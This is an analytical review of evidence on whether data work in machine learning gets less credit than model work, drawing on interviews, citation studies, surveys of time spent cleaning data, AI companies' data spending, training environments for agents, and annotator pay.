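*Building Better Datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) reports on interviews with 18 dataset creators, conducted from July to September 2022. The researchers selected the most cited recent datasets and those behind large commercial models such as GPT-3, then contacted 47 creators. Twelve of the 18 interviewees were at universities when they built their datasets, four at non-profit organisations and two at companies. Private-sector employees were generally reluctant to talk.

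Some of these dataset creators made the familiar complaint that data work is held in low regard. One creator of GLUE, a widely used language benchmark, called it "broadly undervalued" in machine learning. Others seem to have shared the low opinion. They saw their dataset as a menial first step towards a model and did not think of themselves as dataset people.

The history of C4, a huge collection of web text, shows what can follow from that attitude. Nine people at Google worked on the language model it was built for, and they did only as much data work as the model's score seemed to need. *The social construction of datasets* (2024), a second article from the same interviews, quotes one of them as saying that "none of us was the dataset person". To remove pornography, the team applied a ready-made list of rude words unchanged. The filter also threw out health information for gay and transgender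 readers and text in minority dialects of English. The same team member later called it "boneheaded", but explained that it had seemed acceptable because the team wanted a good score on standard benchmarks, most of which don't mention sex.

Other dataset creators cared a great deal but ran short of money. A team filming people assembling IKEA furniture wanted equal numbers of men and women, but it recruited mainly from its own computer science department, and only about a quarter of the participants were women. Standard software for tracking body position turned out to work less well on the women. The team knew about the imbalance but was short of time and money and didn't want to discard the existing footage.

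Orr and Crawford take the small size of most of these teams as a sign of low status. They may be right, but many academic projects are small whatever they produce. The GLUE creator remarked that datasets are probably worth a lot more to industry than to academia, which suggests another explanation. Another creator heard regularly from Amazon employees who used his public dataset, apparently while they waited for permission to use their own company's data. If industry does get most of the benefit, that may be why the teams are small, whatever colleagues think of the work.

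One dataset creator said that papers listing a dataset's flaws are rejected more often, because reviewers copy the list into their reviews. If he is right, peer review penalizes good documentation, which is part of data work. Participants praised a dataset track at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for making data work more visible.

Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people between November 2023 and March 2024 for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024). All had built at least one dataset with fairness as a goal, for example by including people from more countries. One called data "kind of a second-class citizen" in machine-learning research, and another said the discipline does not generally value datasets as contributions. Participants also said that few publication venues prioritize such work, though some conferences now have tracks for it.

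Participants in the same interviews described many difficulties unrelated to esteem. One offered doctors $75 or $100 an hour to label X-rays and similar images but struggled to find any. Another spent two years downloading files by hand because the website did not allow automatic collection. Privacy law in France stopped one team from releasing a clinical dataset. Money and status are perhaps hardest to separate when it comes to maintenance. One participant said that no university or company wants to spend millions more each year to keep a finished dataset up to date, which could be because the work lacks glamour or because it costs so much.

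These participants were also defending both fairness and data work. Several said that most machine-learning researchers don't treat fairness as a priority, so part of the indifference they met may have been towards fairness rather than data. Zhao and colleagues warn that the sample leans towards North America and Europe and that the participants' experiences may not be typical.

### Inside a company that builds language models

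For *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who worked with data for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. All ten named data quality as their main challenge and priority. One described a "big paradigm shift" away from the earlier focus on volume.

The way participants checked quality suggests that the neglect had not ended, even at this one company. All of them scanned examples by eye in a spreadsheet. One would read the first ten and perhaps a few from the middle. Most also wrote their own analysis code, but otherwise they had not settled on a common tool. They also disagreed about what "quality" meant. A participant who worked on data pipelines said that various teams contribute pieces to the training mixture and that nobody really reviews them "because you can't".

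A participant who refined models also described a division of labour, saying that their side assumes the data team "has fixed everything" and looks at the training data only if the model comes out wrong. This resembles the habit from 2020 of calling in the experts after a failure. Specialists in any large organisation also work this way, and the arrangement assumes that there is a data team.

The interviews lasted 30 minutes and covered tools and obstacles, not pay, promotion or prestige, so they are not evidence for or against the reward claim. They do show that a company can rank data quality first and still use crude methods to improve it. The employees gave two explanations for the lack of good tools, neither of which involved status. Those who built tools said the field was too new, while those who built models said the existing tools were too narrow for their needs.

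### The missing comparison

None of these four studies includes a comparable group of people who work only on models, which is a more serious limitation than their small samples. Researchers whose new architectures nobody adopts may also feel undervalued, and so may the engineers who maintain the training software. If model researchers complained just as often, the interviews would be evidence of widespread disappointment in the profession, and the claim that data work is valued less than model work would need other evidence.

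The way researchers chose participants probably inflates the complaint that data work is undervalued, though not in every respect. People who agree to an unpaid hour-long interview about datasets, as Orr and Crawford's participants did, are likely to think that datasets deserve more attention. But those 18 had made some of the most cited datasets in the field, so they were among the best-rewarded people in this line of work. People who built a good dataset that nobody used, or who gave up and switched to working on models, were unlikely to be invited and might have been more critical.

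Start-up engineers in India and well-known dataset creators at Western universities both make this complaint, which lends it some credibility. But their accounts are not entirely independent. The later researchers knew the 2021 study and cite it, and by 2022 its title was a convenient phrase for a frustration that people might earlier have described in other terms.

### Has the complaint changed?

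Studies from 2025 and 2026 still describe data work as undervalued, and the most direct of them are about annotators. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), an account of annotation workshops, starts from an earlier theory that data work is undervalued and largely invisible because low pay feeds the demand for more cheap data and invisibility helps AI look fully automatic. The organisers tried to acknowledge and pay for the labour properly but found it difficult. They told participants they would pay for annotation done between workshops but did not name an amount at first, because they were still debating what would be fair across countries.

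*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) describes the difficulty of setting fair pay at Tattle, a group that builds datasets for online safety. For one early dataset, contributors labelled about 8,000 tweets for abusive language and earned a fixed sum per task. Tattle later came to see experience of abuse as a form of expertise, which makes a flat fee hard to defend but does not settle what the right fee would be. The study adds that pay in the annotation industry remains opaque and that, according to research and press reports, it often falls below the minimum wage in poorer countries.

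Recent evidence on engineers and researchers is more limited. *Advancing Data Equity* (2025) surveyed people who work on language and speech technology. Of these, 76.6% had collected or annotated training data, but only 31.9% had developed ways to measure whether training data were effective, and 23.4% had worked on reducing bias in it. This gap between doing data work and checking the results is consistent with the spreadsheets at Google, though the figures describe people's experience, not how much the work is valued.

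Anaconda, which distributes data-science software, based its *State of Data Science & AI Report* (2025) on a survey of 211 practitioners in August and September 2025. Data quality was among the most common problems they faced in deploying models. When they named the most serious skills gaps, however, the top answers were AI governance, deep learning and prompt writing.

These studies asked different groups different questions, and none repeated the 2020 interviews, so they can't establish a trend. At most, they show that the complaint was still current in 2026 and that pay had become a larger part of it.

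### Where the 80% figure comes from

People often say that data scientists spend 80% of their time preparing data. In *Do data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data?* (2020), Leigh Dodds traced one chain of citations for this claim from an IBM marketing page, through a *Harvard Business Review* post and an IBM blog, to a 2016 survey by CrowdFlower, a company that sold data labelling.

CrowdFlower's *2016 Data Scientist report* (2016) charts what data scientists "spend the most time doing". In it, 60% of respondents named cleaning and organising data, 19% collecting data, 9% looking for patterns and 4% refining algorithms. Somebody who spent 30% of the week on cleaning and less on every other task would count towards the 60%, so these figures are not shares of working time. CIO's *Hottest job?* gives the number of respondents as 80.

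*Forbes* then reported that data scientists spend 60% of their time cleaning data and 19% collecting it, and added the two to get "around 80%", in a passage that Guess quotes on the website Dataversity. The article mistook shares of respondents for shares of time. The mistake was easy to make because the chart appeared under a heading about how data scientists spend their day, and because the answer was already familiar. In August 2014 the *New York Times* had put the share at 50% to 80%, citing "interviews and expert estimates" (quoted in Fontana, 2016, *Challenges Related to Data Cleaning*). CrowdFlower's report mentions that estimate.

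A similar mistake seems to have happened the year before. According to BigDATAwire (2015), a survey for the software company Xplenty found that 30% of business-intelligence staff spent between 50% and 90% of their time cleaning data. Dodds found an article that applied the 50% to 90% figure to such workers in general, without mentioning the 30%. In a mailing-list message titled *Cost of Data Wrangling*, Hellström (2020) passes on a report that cites other sources for the claim, a 2013 survey with a figure of 75% and an MIT study with 80%.

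Surveys that asked directly about shares of time have produced lower numbers. Dodds reports that in 2018 users of Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, put gathering data at about 11% of a typical project and cleaning it at 15%. In Anaconda's 2020 survey, loading and cleaning together took about 45% of data scientists' time, according to *Data Prep Still Dominates Data Scientists' Time, Survey Finds*. Anaconda's *State of Data Science* (2021) put preparation and cleaning at 39%, based on 2,030 answers, slightly more than choosing, training and deploying models combined. The 2022 figure was 38%, according to VentureBeat's *What are data scientists' biggest concerns?*.

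These figures come from respondents' estimates of their own weeks rather than from time sheets, and the seven averages in the 2021 report add up to 106%. Anaconda recruited its respondents through social media, its own website and its mailing list. Categories also vary between surveys, and counting loading files as preparation produces a higher figure. A quarter to a half of working time is about as precise an estimate as the surveys can support.

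Newer figures are scarce. The 2025 Anaconda report does not give the share of time spent on each task. *2025 State of Data Analysts in the Age of AI* (2025), a software vendor's survey of 1,400 people, found that analysts in the UK spent 11.29 hours a week collecting and preparing data, the most of any country covered. That is less than a third of a full-time job, and analysts are not the same group as data scientists.

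Even an accurate figure would be weak evidence of neglect. Employers who pay expensive people to spend two days a week on data may value the work, or they may have failed to buy decent tools for it. The comments around the surveys are more revealing. CrowdFlower's chief executive told CIO that it was a "humongous waste" for hard-to-hire people to clean data, though his company sold the alternative. Anaconda complained in its 2020 report that preparation takes time away from "real data science work", but a year later it wrote that a person should stay involved because people supply context and catch errors. Dodds had objected to the whole framing, arguing that getting to know the data is a data scientist's job.

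The share of time spent on data work may soon become an even weaker measure of how much that work is valued. In Anaconda's *State of Data Science Report*, a survey released in January 2025, 67% of respondents said they used AI for cleaning, visualising and analysing data. If software takes over the tedious part, the hours will fall whether or not the people who do the rest are held in higher regard.

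## What published papers and citations show

Researchers have read published papers to see what their peers present as an achievement, and have counted datasets and citations to see what their peers use. Unlike interviews, published papers don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit.

### What researchers present as a contribution

Wagstaff (2012), in *Machine Learning that Matters*, surveyed 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main meetings. Of the 148 papers that included experiments, 55 used tables from the UCI archive, 57 used synthetic data (generated by a program), and 34 used only data from one or both of these sources. Only one paper explained what its results meant for the subject the data came from.

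Wagstaff, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, put much of the blame on reviewers. A useful project starts with finding a problem and collecting data, and ends with persuading somebody to adopt the result. Wagstaff argued that reviewers gave credit only for the stage in between, because they took a "machine learning contribution" to mean a new algorithm or theoretical analysis. Many people had competed to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms, but Wagstaff saw no sign that this had affected botany or mycology.

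The survey covers only accepted papers, so Wagstaff's claims about reviewers rest on an insider's judgement rather than a count. Reusing UCI datasets is also sensible for comparing a new algorithm with old ones. It is harder to excuse the fact that only one paper interpreted its results, though Wagstaff grants that almost none of the people using these datasets were experts in the relevant science.

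In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) studied how researchers write about the datasets they create. They sampled papers on many tasks from a collection of 50,694 computer-vision papers, listed the datasets those papers used or cited, and followed the references to further datasets, which gave them 487 datasets in total. They coded the documentation of 113 of these. Thirteen had more than 4,000 citations each, and the other 100 were sampled in proportion from datasets of faces, bodies and everything else. They treated each major ImageNet paper separately, so they had 114 publications to read.

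Only 15 of the 114 papers were entirely about the dataset. The main contribution was the dataset in 59 and a method in 53, and 97 included some new algorithm. On average, 41% of a paper's paragraphs described the data, but few papers were near that average. Most either described little except the dataset or barely described it.

Scheuerman and colleagues conclude that computer vision values model work over data work. The 97 papers with an algorithm could mean that people who wanted to publish a dataset felt obliged to add an algorithm. But many teams may have set out to build a method and needed data for it, which seems likely for the 53 papers whose main contribution was the method. Teams that publish a new benchmark also have a practical reason to include a method, because it gives other researchers a first score to beat. The study has no matching set of method papers, so it can't show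 whether researchers describe their models more carefully than their data.

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied the 100 most-cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and marked every quality the writers treated as desirable. Performance appeared in 96 papers, generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) in 89, building on past work in 88, quantitative evidence in 85, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. Pairs of readers agreed only moderately on which values a given paper expressed but agreed well on the ranking, so the order is more reliable than the exact figures.

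Careful data work is not among the leading values. Claims of novelty mostly referred to a new method or theorem, and Birhane and colleagues found that researchers kept reusing the same datasets for years or decades without criticising them. Researchers who value performance can still work on data, except where a contest fixes the training data. The sample also contains only highly cited papers. Perhaps 96% of rarely cited papers emphasise performance too, in which case that emphasis would not explain why some papers are cited more than others.

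A larger study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025), used word lists to detect ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Computer-vision researchers again stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. But Jiang and colleagues treat the phrase "create a dataset" as a claim of novelty, alongside "propose a technique". If they are right that the field sees it this way, researchers can earn credit for originality by creating a dataset, but probably not by repairing an old one. Word lists are crude, however, and Birhane and colleagues had found that automatic labelling favours the values that are easiest to spot.

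Researchers often say little about their data, even in highly cited papers. Liem, Taşcılar and Demetriou (2024), in *A quest through interconnected datasets*, tried to trace the origins of every dataset behind the five most-cited papers of 2021 and 2022 at ICASSP, a leading conference on audio and signal processing. Taşcılar, then an undergraduate, had planned a literature review of annotation practices. The papers contained so little of the necessary information that the project became a search through websites, README files and Japanese manuals translated with Google Translate. Dataset creators rarely answered the team's emails.

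Four of the five papers named their datasets only in passing. One of them presented a speech-processing toolkit tested on 25 collections for speech recognition alone, and on several more for other tasks. Three of the collections came from the same set of recordings, published in 1991, of people reading the *Wall Street Journal* aloud, and half of another was identical to an earlier release. Five papers are too few to establish how common such overlaps are, and one person did most of the tracing. But the papers do show that a paper's data can be much less varied than the number of datasets suggests.

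### How research came to concentrate on a few datasets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured which datasets researchers use across most of machine learning. They used Papers With Code, a website where Facebook's AI laboratory and many volunteers catalogued tasks, datasets and results. After someone added a dataset, software linked it to papers that mentioned its name. In June 2021 the site listed 4,384 datasets, and the team collected 60,647 papers linked to them.

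Matching names produces false links, because a paper can mention ImageNet several times without using it. Koch and colleagues therefore kept a link only if the paper and the dataset shared a task label, such as "face recognition". Some of the most popular datasets, including ImageNet, had no task labels, so two of the researchers read the original papers and labelled the 90 most-used of these datasets by hand. They then limited the task analysis to the 133 larger tasks. The links don't distinguish datasets used to train a model from those used only to test one, so the counts include both.

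To measure concentration, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if researchers use all of a task's datasets equally and 1 if they use only one of them. The calculation takes the average difference in use between pairs of datasets and divides it by twice the average use. With $n$ datasets, where $x_i$ is the number of papers using dataset $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average, the version that corrects for small samples is

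$$G = \frac{1}{2\bar{x}} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_i - x_j|}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose a task has four datasets, used in 2, 5, 8 and 25 papers. The average is 10 papers per dataset, and the average difference between two datasets is 12. Dividing 12 by twice the average, or 20, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.60.

By 2020, the median coefficient for a real task was also 0.60. After adjusting for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. That rise is about two-thirds of the gap in income inequality between Slovenia (0.246) and the United States (0.414), according to the figures they quote. The upward trend remained when they used a different measure of concentration, though it was weaker in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.

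The team also checked whether researchers used datasets made for their own task or borrowed them from another. These are the medians across tasks:

| Tasks | Share of use that went to borrowed datasets | Share of datasets that people made for the task |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Natural language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |

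Researchers working on a typical task mostly used datasets made for other tasks, even though most of the available datasets had been made for theirs. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49% of papers tested on a dataset designed for generating images. Koch gave a social reason for this in the AIhub interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). A researcher may know of a more suitable dataset but still need a widely recognised one for the paper to seem legitimate.

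This suggests that part of the problem behind the claimed shortfall is that too few researchers use new datasets. If a conference rewarded people for making more datasets but reviewers still expected results on the familiar ones, many of the new datasets would go unused.

The popular datasets come from very few institutions. Koch and colleagues credited each dataset to the institution of its paper's last author and found that twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use. When they also kept the doubtful links, nine accounted for more than half: Princeton, Stanford, Microsoft, AT&T, Max Planck, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Google, New York University and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, in that order. Koch told AIhub that most such institutions owe their position to one or two datasets. Princeton, where Li's team began ImageNet, fits this pattern.

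These findings don't prove that the field neglects data. Some concentration on the same datasets helps researchers compare methods. Koch and colleagues also note that some datasets need material that few institutions have, such as medical records or driving logs. They did not calculate a Gini coefficient for model architectures, which might be just as high. Their source contained only 58.9% of the papers from ten leading conferences, though these had received 89.3% of the citations. If the missing, little-cited papers tended to use obscure datasets, the real concentration was somewhat lower than the study measured.

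*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) examined 3,765 benchmarks from the same website and found an equally lopsided pattern. The top 10% of language datasets were used in as many papers as the other 90%, and the top 5% of computer vision datasets were used in as many as the other 95%. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates.

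Ott and colleagues then compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Of the popular datasets, 35% had their own public leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones, and 50% had a first or last author at a top university or company, compared with 20%. The difference in affiliation could mean that famous institutions make better datasets or that people trust famous institutions, and we can't tell which from a sample of 40. The leaderboard finding suggests that builders can make a dataset more popular by making it convenient to compete on, which doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

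Newer counts cover narrower areas. *LAND* (2026) covers datasets from 2015 to 2025 for neuromorphic computing, which imitates the way nerve cells signal. Most papers that introduced a dataset cited only one other neuromorphic dataset paper, and this did not improve over the decade. Evidently dataset builders, as well as method researchers, give little credit for dataset work.

### Famous dataset papers and ordinary ones

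The best evidence against the reward claim is that some dataset papers are among the most cited in the field. ImageNet is the obvious example, but 13 vision datasets have more than 4,000 citations. In reading comprehension, where a system answers questions about a passage, *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) ranks the question collection SQuAD first among datasets in total citations and citations per month. Large companies also depend on public datasets. In *Data Engineering for Everyone* (2021), Reddi, Diamos and colleagues checked nearly 2,000 papers from Facebook, Google and Microsoft and found that 78.3% used open data, even though these companies hold enormous private collections.

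So a successful dataset can bring its makers as much academic credit as almost any model, but average citation counts are a poor guide to how often that happens. If nine dataset papers had 10 citations each and a tenth had 5,000, their average would be 509, but their median, or middle value, would be 10. Ten method papers with 40 citations each would have an average and a median of 40. A department that employed all ten dataset builders would have good reason to be pleased with them, but a doctoral student, who may have time to build only one dataset, would usually have done better with a method.

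Excluding the 14 most-cited papers, Scheuerman and colleagues found that the vision dataset papers in their collection averaged 421 citations, with a median of 165. That median is very high for computer science. In *D3* (2022), a catalogue of more than 6.3 million computer science papers, most have fewer than ten citations and many have none.

These results don't establish that dataset papers usually do well. Half of the datasets dated from 2012 or earlier, so their papers had about nine years or more to collect citations. More importantly, Scheuerman and colleagues found many of the datasets by looking at what other researchers had used, so a dataset that everyone ignored had little chance of entering the collection, though it does include some ignored papers. A fair test would follow all the dataset and method papers from the same conference and year, including the failures.

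In *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?*, Kotti, Kravvaritis and colleagues (2021) studied citations to dataset papers in software engineering. Mining Software Repositories, a conference on the records of software projects, has had a special track for dataset papers since 2013. Kotti and colleagues collected the citations to these papers and to similar ones from earlier years, then read the citing studies to separate "strong" citations, where researchers had used the data, from passing mentions.

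Researchers had used 65% of the datasets in other studies. However, a few datasets accounted for much of this use, and many of the strong citations came from the teams that built the datasets. Overall, the dataset papers received fewer citations than the conference's other papers. Both groups of papers had the same audience, so this comparison supports the reward claim more strongly than any list of famous papers counts against it.

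This evidence is still limited, because habits in software engineering may differ from those in machine learning and the comparison doesn't adjust for effort. In a survey by the same team, the makers of these datasets had usually gathered the data for another study. If writing it up took only a few extra weeks, a modest number of citations may have been a good result for the effort.

Citations are also an imprecise measure of use. Ott and colleagues sampled 365 papers that cited at least one of 20 benchmark datasets and found that only a small fraction reported a result on the benchmark they cited. Some of the remaining papers may cite a dataset because the researchers used it for training, and others may mention it only as an example in the introduction.

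### What the counts leave out

Testing a claim about reviewers' taste requires evidence about rejected papers, which is hard to obtain. NeurIPS makes a rejected submission public only if its authors agree. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered this restriction in *APRES*, when they assembled 26,707 papers and reviews from two leading conferences. Researchers who feel that reviewers treated them unfairly may be more or less willing than others to agree.

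Liem and colleagues report that NeurIPS rejected an earlier version of the values study by Birhane and colleagues, with one reviewer calling it "not surprising or deep". Reviewers also complained that Luccioni and Crawford's history of ImageNet proposed no new idea or method. Both works criticise how the field behaves and neither introduces a training dataset, so they are weak evidence of how reviewers treat dataset papers. Both were also eventually published. Reviewing is partly luck as well, since two NeurIPS committees judging the same submissions disagreed on about a quarter of them in both 2014 and 2021.

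Comparing accepted with rejected dataset papers is more informative than collecting complaints. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) compares the two groups at NeurIPS on a set of criteria for documentation and quality control, and reports similar results for both. This doesn't support the claim by one of Orr and Crawford's interviewees that listing a dataset's flaws makes rejection more likely. It doesn't refute the claim either, because a paper can follow good procedures without listing any flaws.

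Much data work never becomes a paper. A company that fixes the labels in its own training set has little reason to tell competitors how. Reddi and colleagues observe that work on large datasets has often been a sideline to research on architectures or algorithms, so even when a team publishes, the data may get only a few paragraphs in a paper about the model, and citations to that paper count as credit for model work. People who maintain an old dataset usually produce nothing new to cite, however useful their work is.

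Low citation counts can also have causes other than researchers' preferences. *Examining Citations of Natural Language Processing Literature* (2020) notes that papers in small research areas collect fewer citations. If few laboratories study a language, even an excellent collection of recordings in it will have few users, as will an excellent method for it.

Cost is the main rival explanation for why there are few widely used datasets. Koch told AIhub that a really good dataset can cost millions of dollars, but the price depends partly on technique. Reddi and colleagues projected that labelling a collection of about 87,000 hours of transcribed speech by hand would cost $10 million. They report spending less than $20,000 by using existing data and machine-learning tools such as speech synthesis. The savings came from research into how to make datasets cheaply. That research is itself data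 work, so if the field gave it little credit, datasets would stay expensive.

Natural language processing researchers make more of their own datasets and borrow fewer than other machine learning researchers. Koch and colleagues suggest that text may be easier to obtain and label than images. Koch also heard from a colleague that the field already had respected places to publish datasets. Language researchers may therefore have had both easier data to work with and a better reward for working on it, so it is hard to separate their preferences from the effort that datasets require.

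## Hiring, pay and spending in industry

Much corporate data work is never published in a paper, so it isn't reflected in citation counts. Spending and pay are another way to see what companies value, but companies publish few figures on either. Most of the available figures come from journalists who obtained internal documents or spoke to insiders.

### What AI companies spend on data

Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruits professionals to write and grade training material for AI developers. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a report by the US outlet The Information, which had seen a Mercor financial document. 茄子 (2026) summarises the report in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of the revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor's main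 clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also pay Mercor to evaluate models, so only part of the revenue was for training data.

Investors value such suppliers highly. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports the company's latest funding round. According to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese feature, Scale AI, an older supplier, was worth more than $29 billion when Meta invested in it in 2025. The feature adds that UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was reportedly in talks to raise money at a $2.5 billion valuation. Moonshot AI, now a leading Chinese model developer, had raised money at about the same valuation two years earlier. People used to regard firms like UniPat as mere outsourcers, because "data outsourcing" long meant tagging pictures and text.

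Industry insiders told 硅星人 that a record of someone using an app can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a full recording of an office task for about 10,000 yuan. When the founder of a profitable app company asked a friend at DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer, where the technology was heading, the friend advised him to stop making products and sell his data.

Chinese developers also buy training data from abroad. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a *Forbes* estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia, partly to win such clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

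These sums are still small beside the cost of computing. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development, according to audited figures cited in 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026). It had expected to spend over $9 billion that year on training models alone. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* mentions a forecast of $500 million for acquiring training data in one year, falling to $200 million a year afterwards. Even the higher figure is less than 3% of OpenAI's 2025 spending on research and development.

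That percentage is a poor measure of priorities. The data forecast probably predates the recent boom in expert-written data. It also covers only acquisition, while much of the cost of data work is the salaries of a company's own engineers and the computing they use to filter or generate data. Prices matter too, because a large training run needs many expensive chips however carefully the team has prepared the data.

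### Practice environments for agents

Some of the newest spending goes on practice environments, which are simulated workplaces for agents (models that carry out tasks by using software). Developers train agents in them by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well. An environment needs a task, a copy of the software used to do it, and a program, called a verifier, that checks the result.

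The task might be to correct an invoice in a mock accounting system. The agent makes many attempts, and after each one the verifier looks up the invoice and awards a point if the amount is right. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful sequences of actions more likely.

*AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (Çelebi, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies investing in reinforcement learning (RL) environments. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Anthropic's actual spending may have been quite different.

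Programming suited this method early because a computer can check whether code runs. No program can check whether a financial analysis or advertising copy is good, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on Mercor's workers, describes one such project, in which several hundred people made up questions users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

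Reinforcement learning environments involve both data work and model work. The agent's attempts become training examples, so building an environment is a way of collecting data. But the verifier determines what the training rewards, so designing it is close to choosing a training objective. A company could therefore spend heavily on environments while its researchers still had little regard for cleaning datasets.

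### Pay and hiring inside the laboratories

OpenAI is setting aside about $20 billion in extra stock through 2030 to compete for top researchers and engineers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. Meta has reportedly offered leading experts nine-figure pay packages. Neither figure separates people who work on data from people who work on models, so we can't tell from them which group earns more.

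A fair pay comparison would use data and model jobs at the same company, in the same city and at the same seniority. Job titles would make even this difficult, because a "research engineer" may spend the week training models, filtering text or both. UniPat's founder, Li Kuan, trained models and prepared training material at Qwen, Alibaba's model project, and led much of that work. The data work evidently didn't deter investors, though one founder's success is weak evidence of other staff's prospects.

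Hiring based on publications could put data specialists at a disadvantage even where pay scales are equal. Practitioners interviewed in 2020 said that papers about models helped people get jobs. Any employer can check a paper, but someone who has spent three years improving a private dataset may have nothing to show. An employer that used papers to decide whom to interview would miss some of these people even if it valued data work. The disadvantage would be smaller at companies that rely on practical tests or recommendations from former colleagues.

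Some industry insiders have invested their own money in data. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, reports that investors in Bespoke Labs, which makes training environments, included people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Investing is stronger evidence of their views than a remark in an interview, because they lose money if they are wrong. It shows that they expect environments to be profitable, but not necessarily that they admire the people who build them.

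### How data work can be prized and still go uncredited

Suppose an engineer finds that removing a certain kind of web page from the training data makes a model better at arithmetic. Colleagues see the improvement, and a manager can reward it with a promotion. But a competitor that learned of the filter might copy it within days, so the company keeps it secret, and the more useful the filter is, the more reason the company has to do so. People outside the company see only a better model and cannot cite the work behind it.

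A finished dataset is even easier to exploit than an idea, since a rival with a copy can start training on it at once. Suppliers hold material for several competing laboratories, which makes them a security risk. In March 2026 attackers breached the supplier Mercor, exposing about four terabytes of data and leading to a class action. Meta suspended its work with the company and, according to 茄子, had not resumed it by late July.

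Publishing data also carries legal risk. A list of the books or photographs in a training set would help their owners decide whether to sue, and courts have yet to agree on how copyright applies to training. Companies may not know what they are allowed to use. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% omitted licence information, and more than half of the licence entries that did exist were wrong. A developer that inherits such a collection can't easily tell whether publishing its contents would reveal an infringement.

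Jia and colleagues also compiled 73 deals in which AI developers and others bought data such as news, images, academic texts and social-media posts. The price was undisclosed in 57 of them. OpenAI was the buyer in 24, and the buyer was undisclosed in eight. The list includes only deals that somebody had made public, so the market as a whole is probably less transparent. It doesn't measure how much developers reveal about filtering and mixing data after they buy it, which is most of their own data work.

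The disclosed prices of the deals added up to $677.3 million, but very little of this went to the people who had created the material. Only six deals mentioned sharing revenue with them, and the only one of these with a published figure involved about $2,500. Reddit had earned $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

Secrecy is a good explanation for why companies' data work gets little public credit. It is a weaker explanation for why data work gets less credit than model work, because companies also have reasons to hide new architectures and training methods. Secrecy widens that gap only if companies publish their model work more freely than their data work. It doesn't explain the low status of data work at universities, where researchers usually want others to use their datasets.

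### What annotators earn

Annotators' pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys. Yang (2026), in *An AI job boom?*, describes the first ten interviews in an ongoing study of data workers in China and Australia. Most did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in pictures for self-driving cars, and usually earned A$6 a day or less. A larger American study, AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, found a median wage of $15 an hour.

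| Work | Reported pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist tasks for people with a PhD or equivalent, mainly in rich countries | A$400–800 an hour | Yang |
| Legal work for AI laboratories, as advertised | $400 an hour | PYMNTS |
| Copywriting, as advertised to a future Mercor worker | From $45 an hour | 凤凰网 |
| Data work of many kinds in the US | $15 an hour (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| General labelling, from interviews in China and Australia | A$6 a day or less | Yang |

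The top rates partly reflect what specialists could earn elsewhere, since a lawyer has little reason to train a model for $15 an hour. Yang adds that the best-paid tasks are rare and hard to get. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors and says that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Its payments to contractors in the first half of 2026 average roughly $525 per person per week, which is less than 12 hours' pay at $45 an hour. This is a crude average of figures from different sources, but it also suggests that few of these people work close to full time at a professional's rate.

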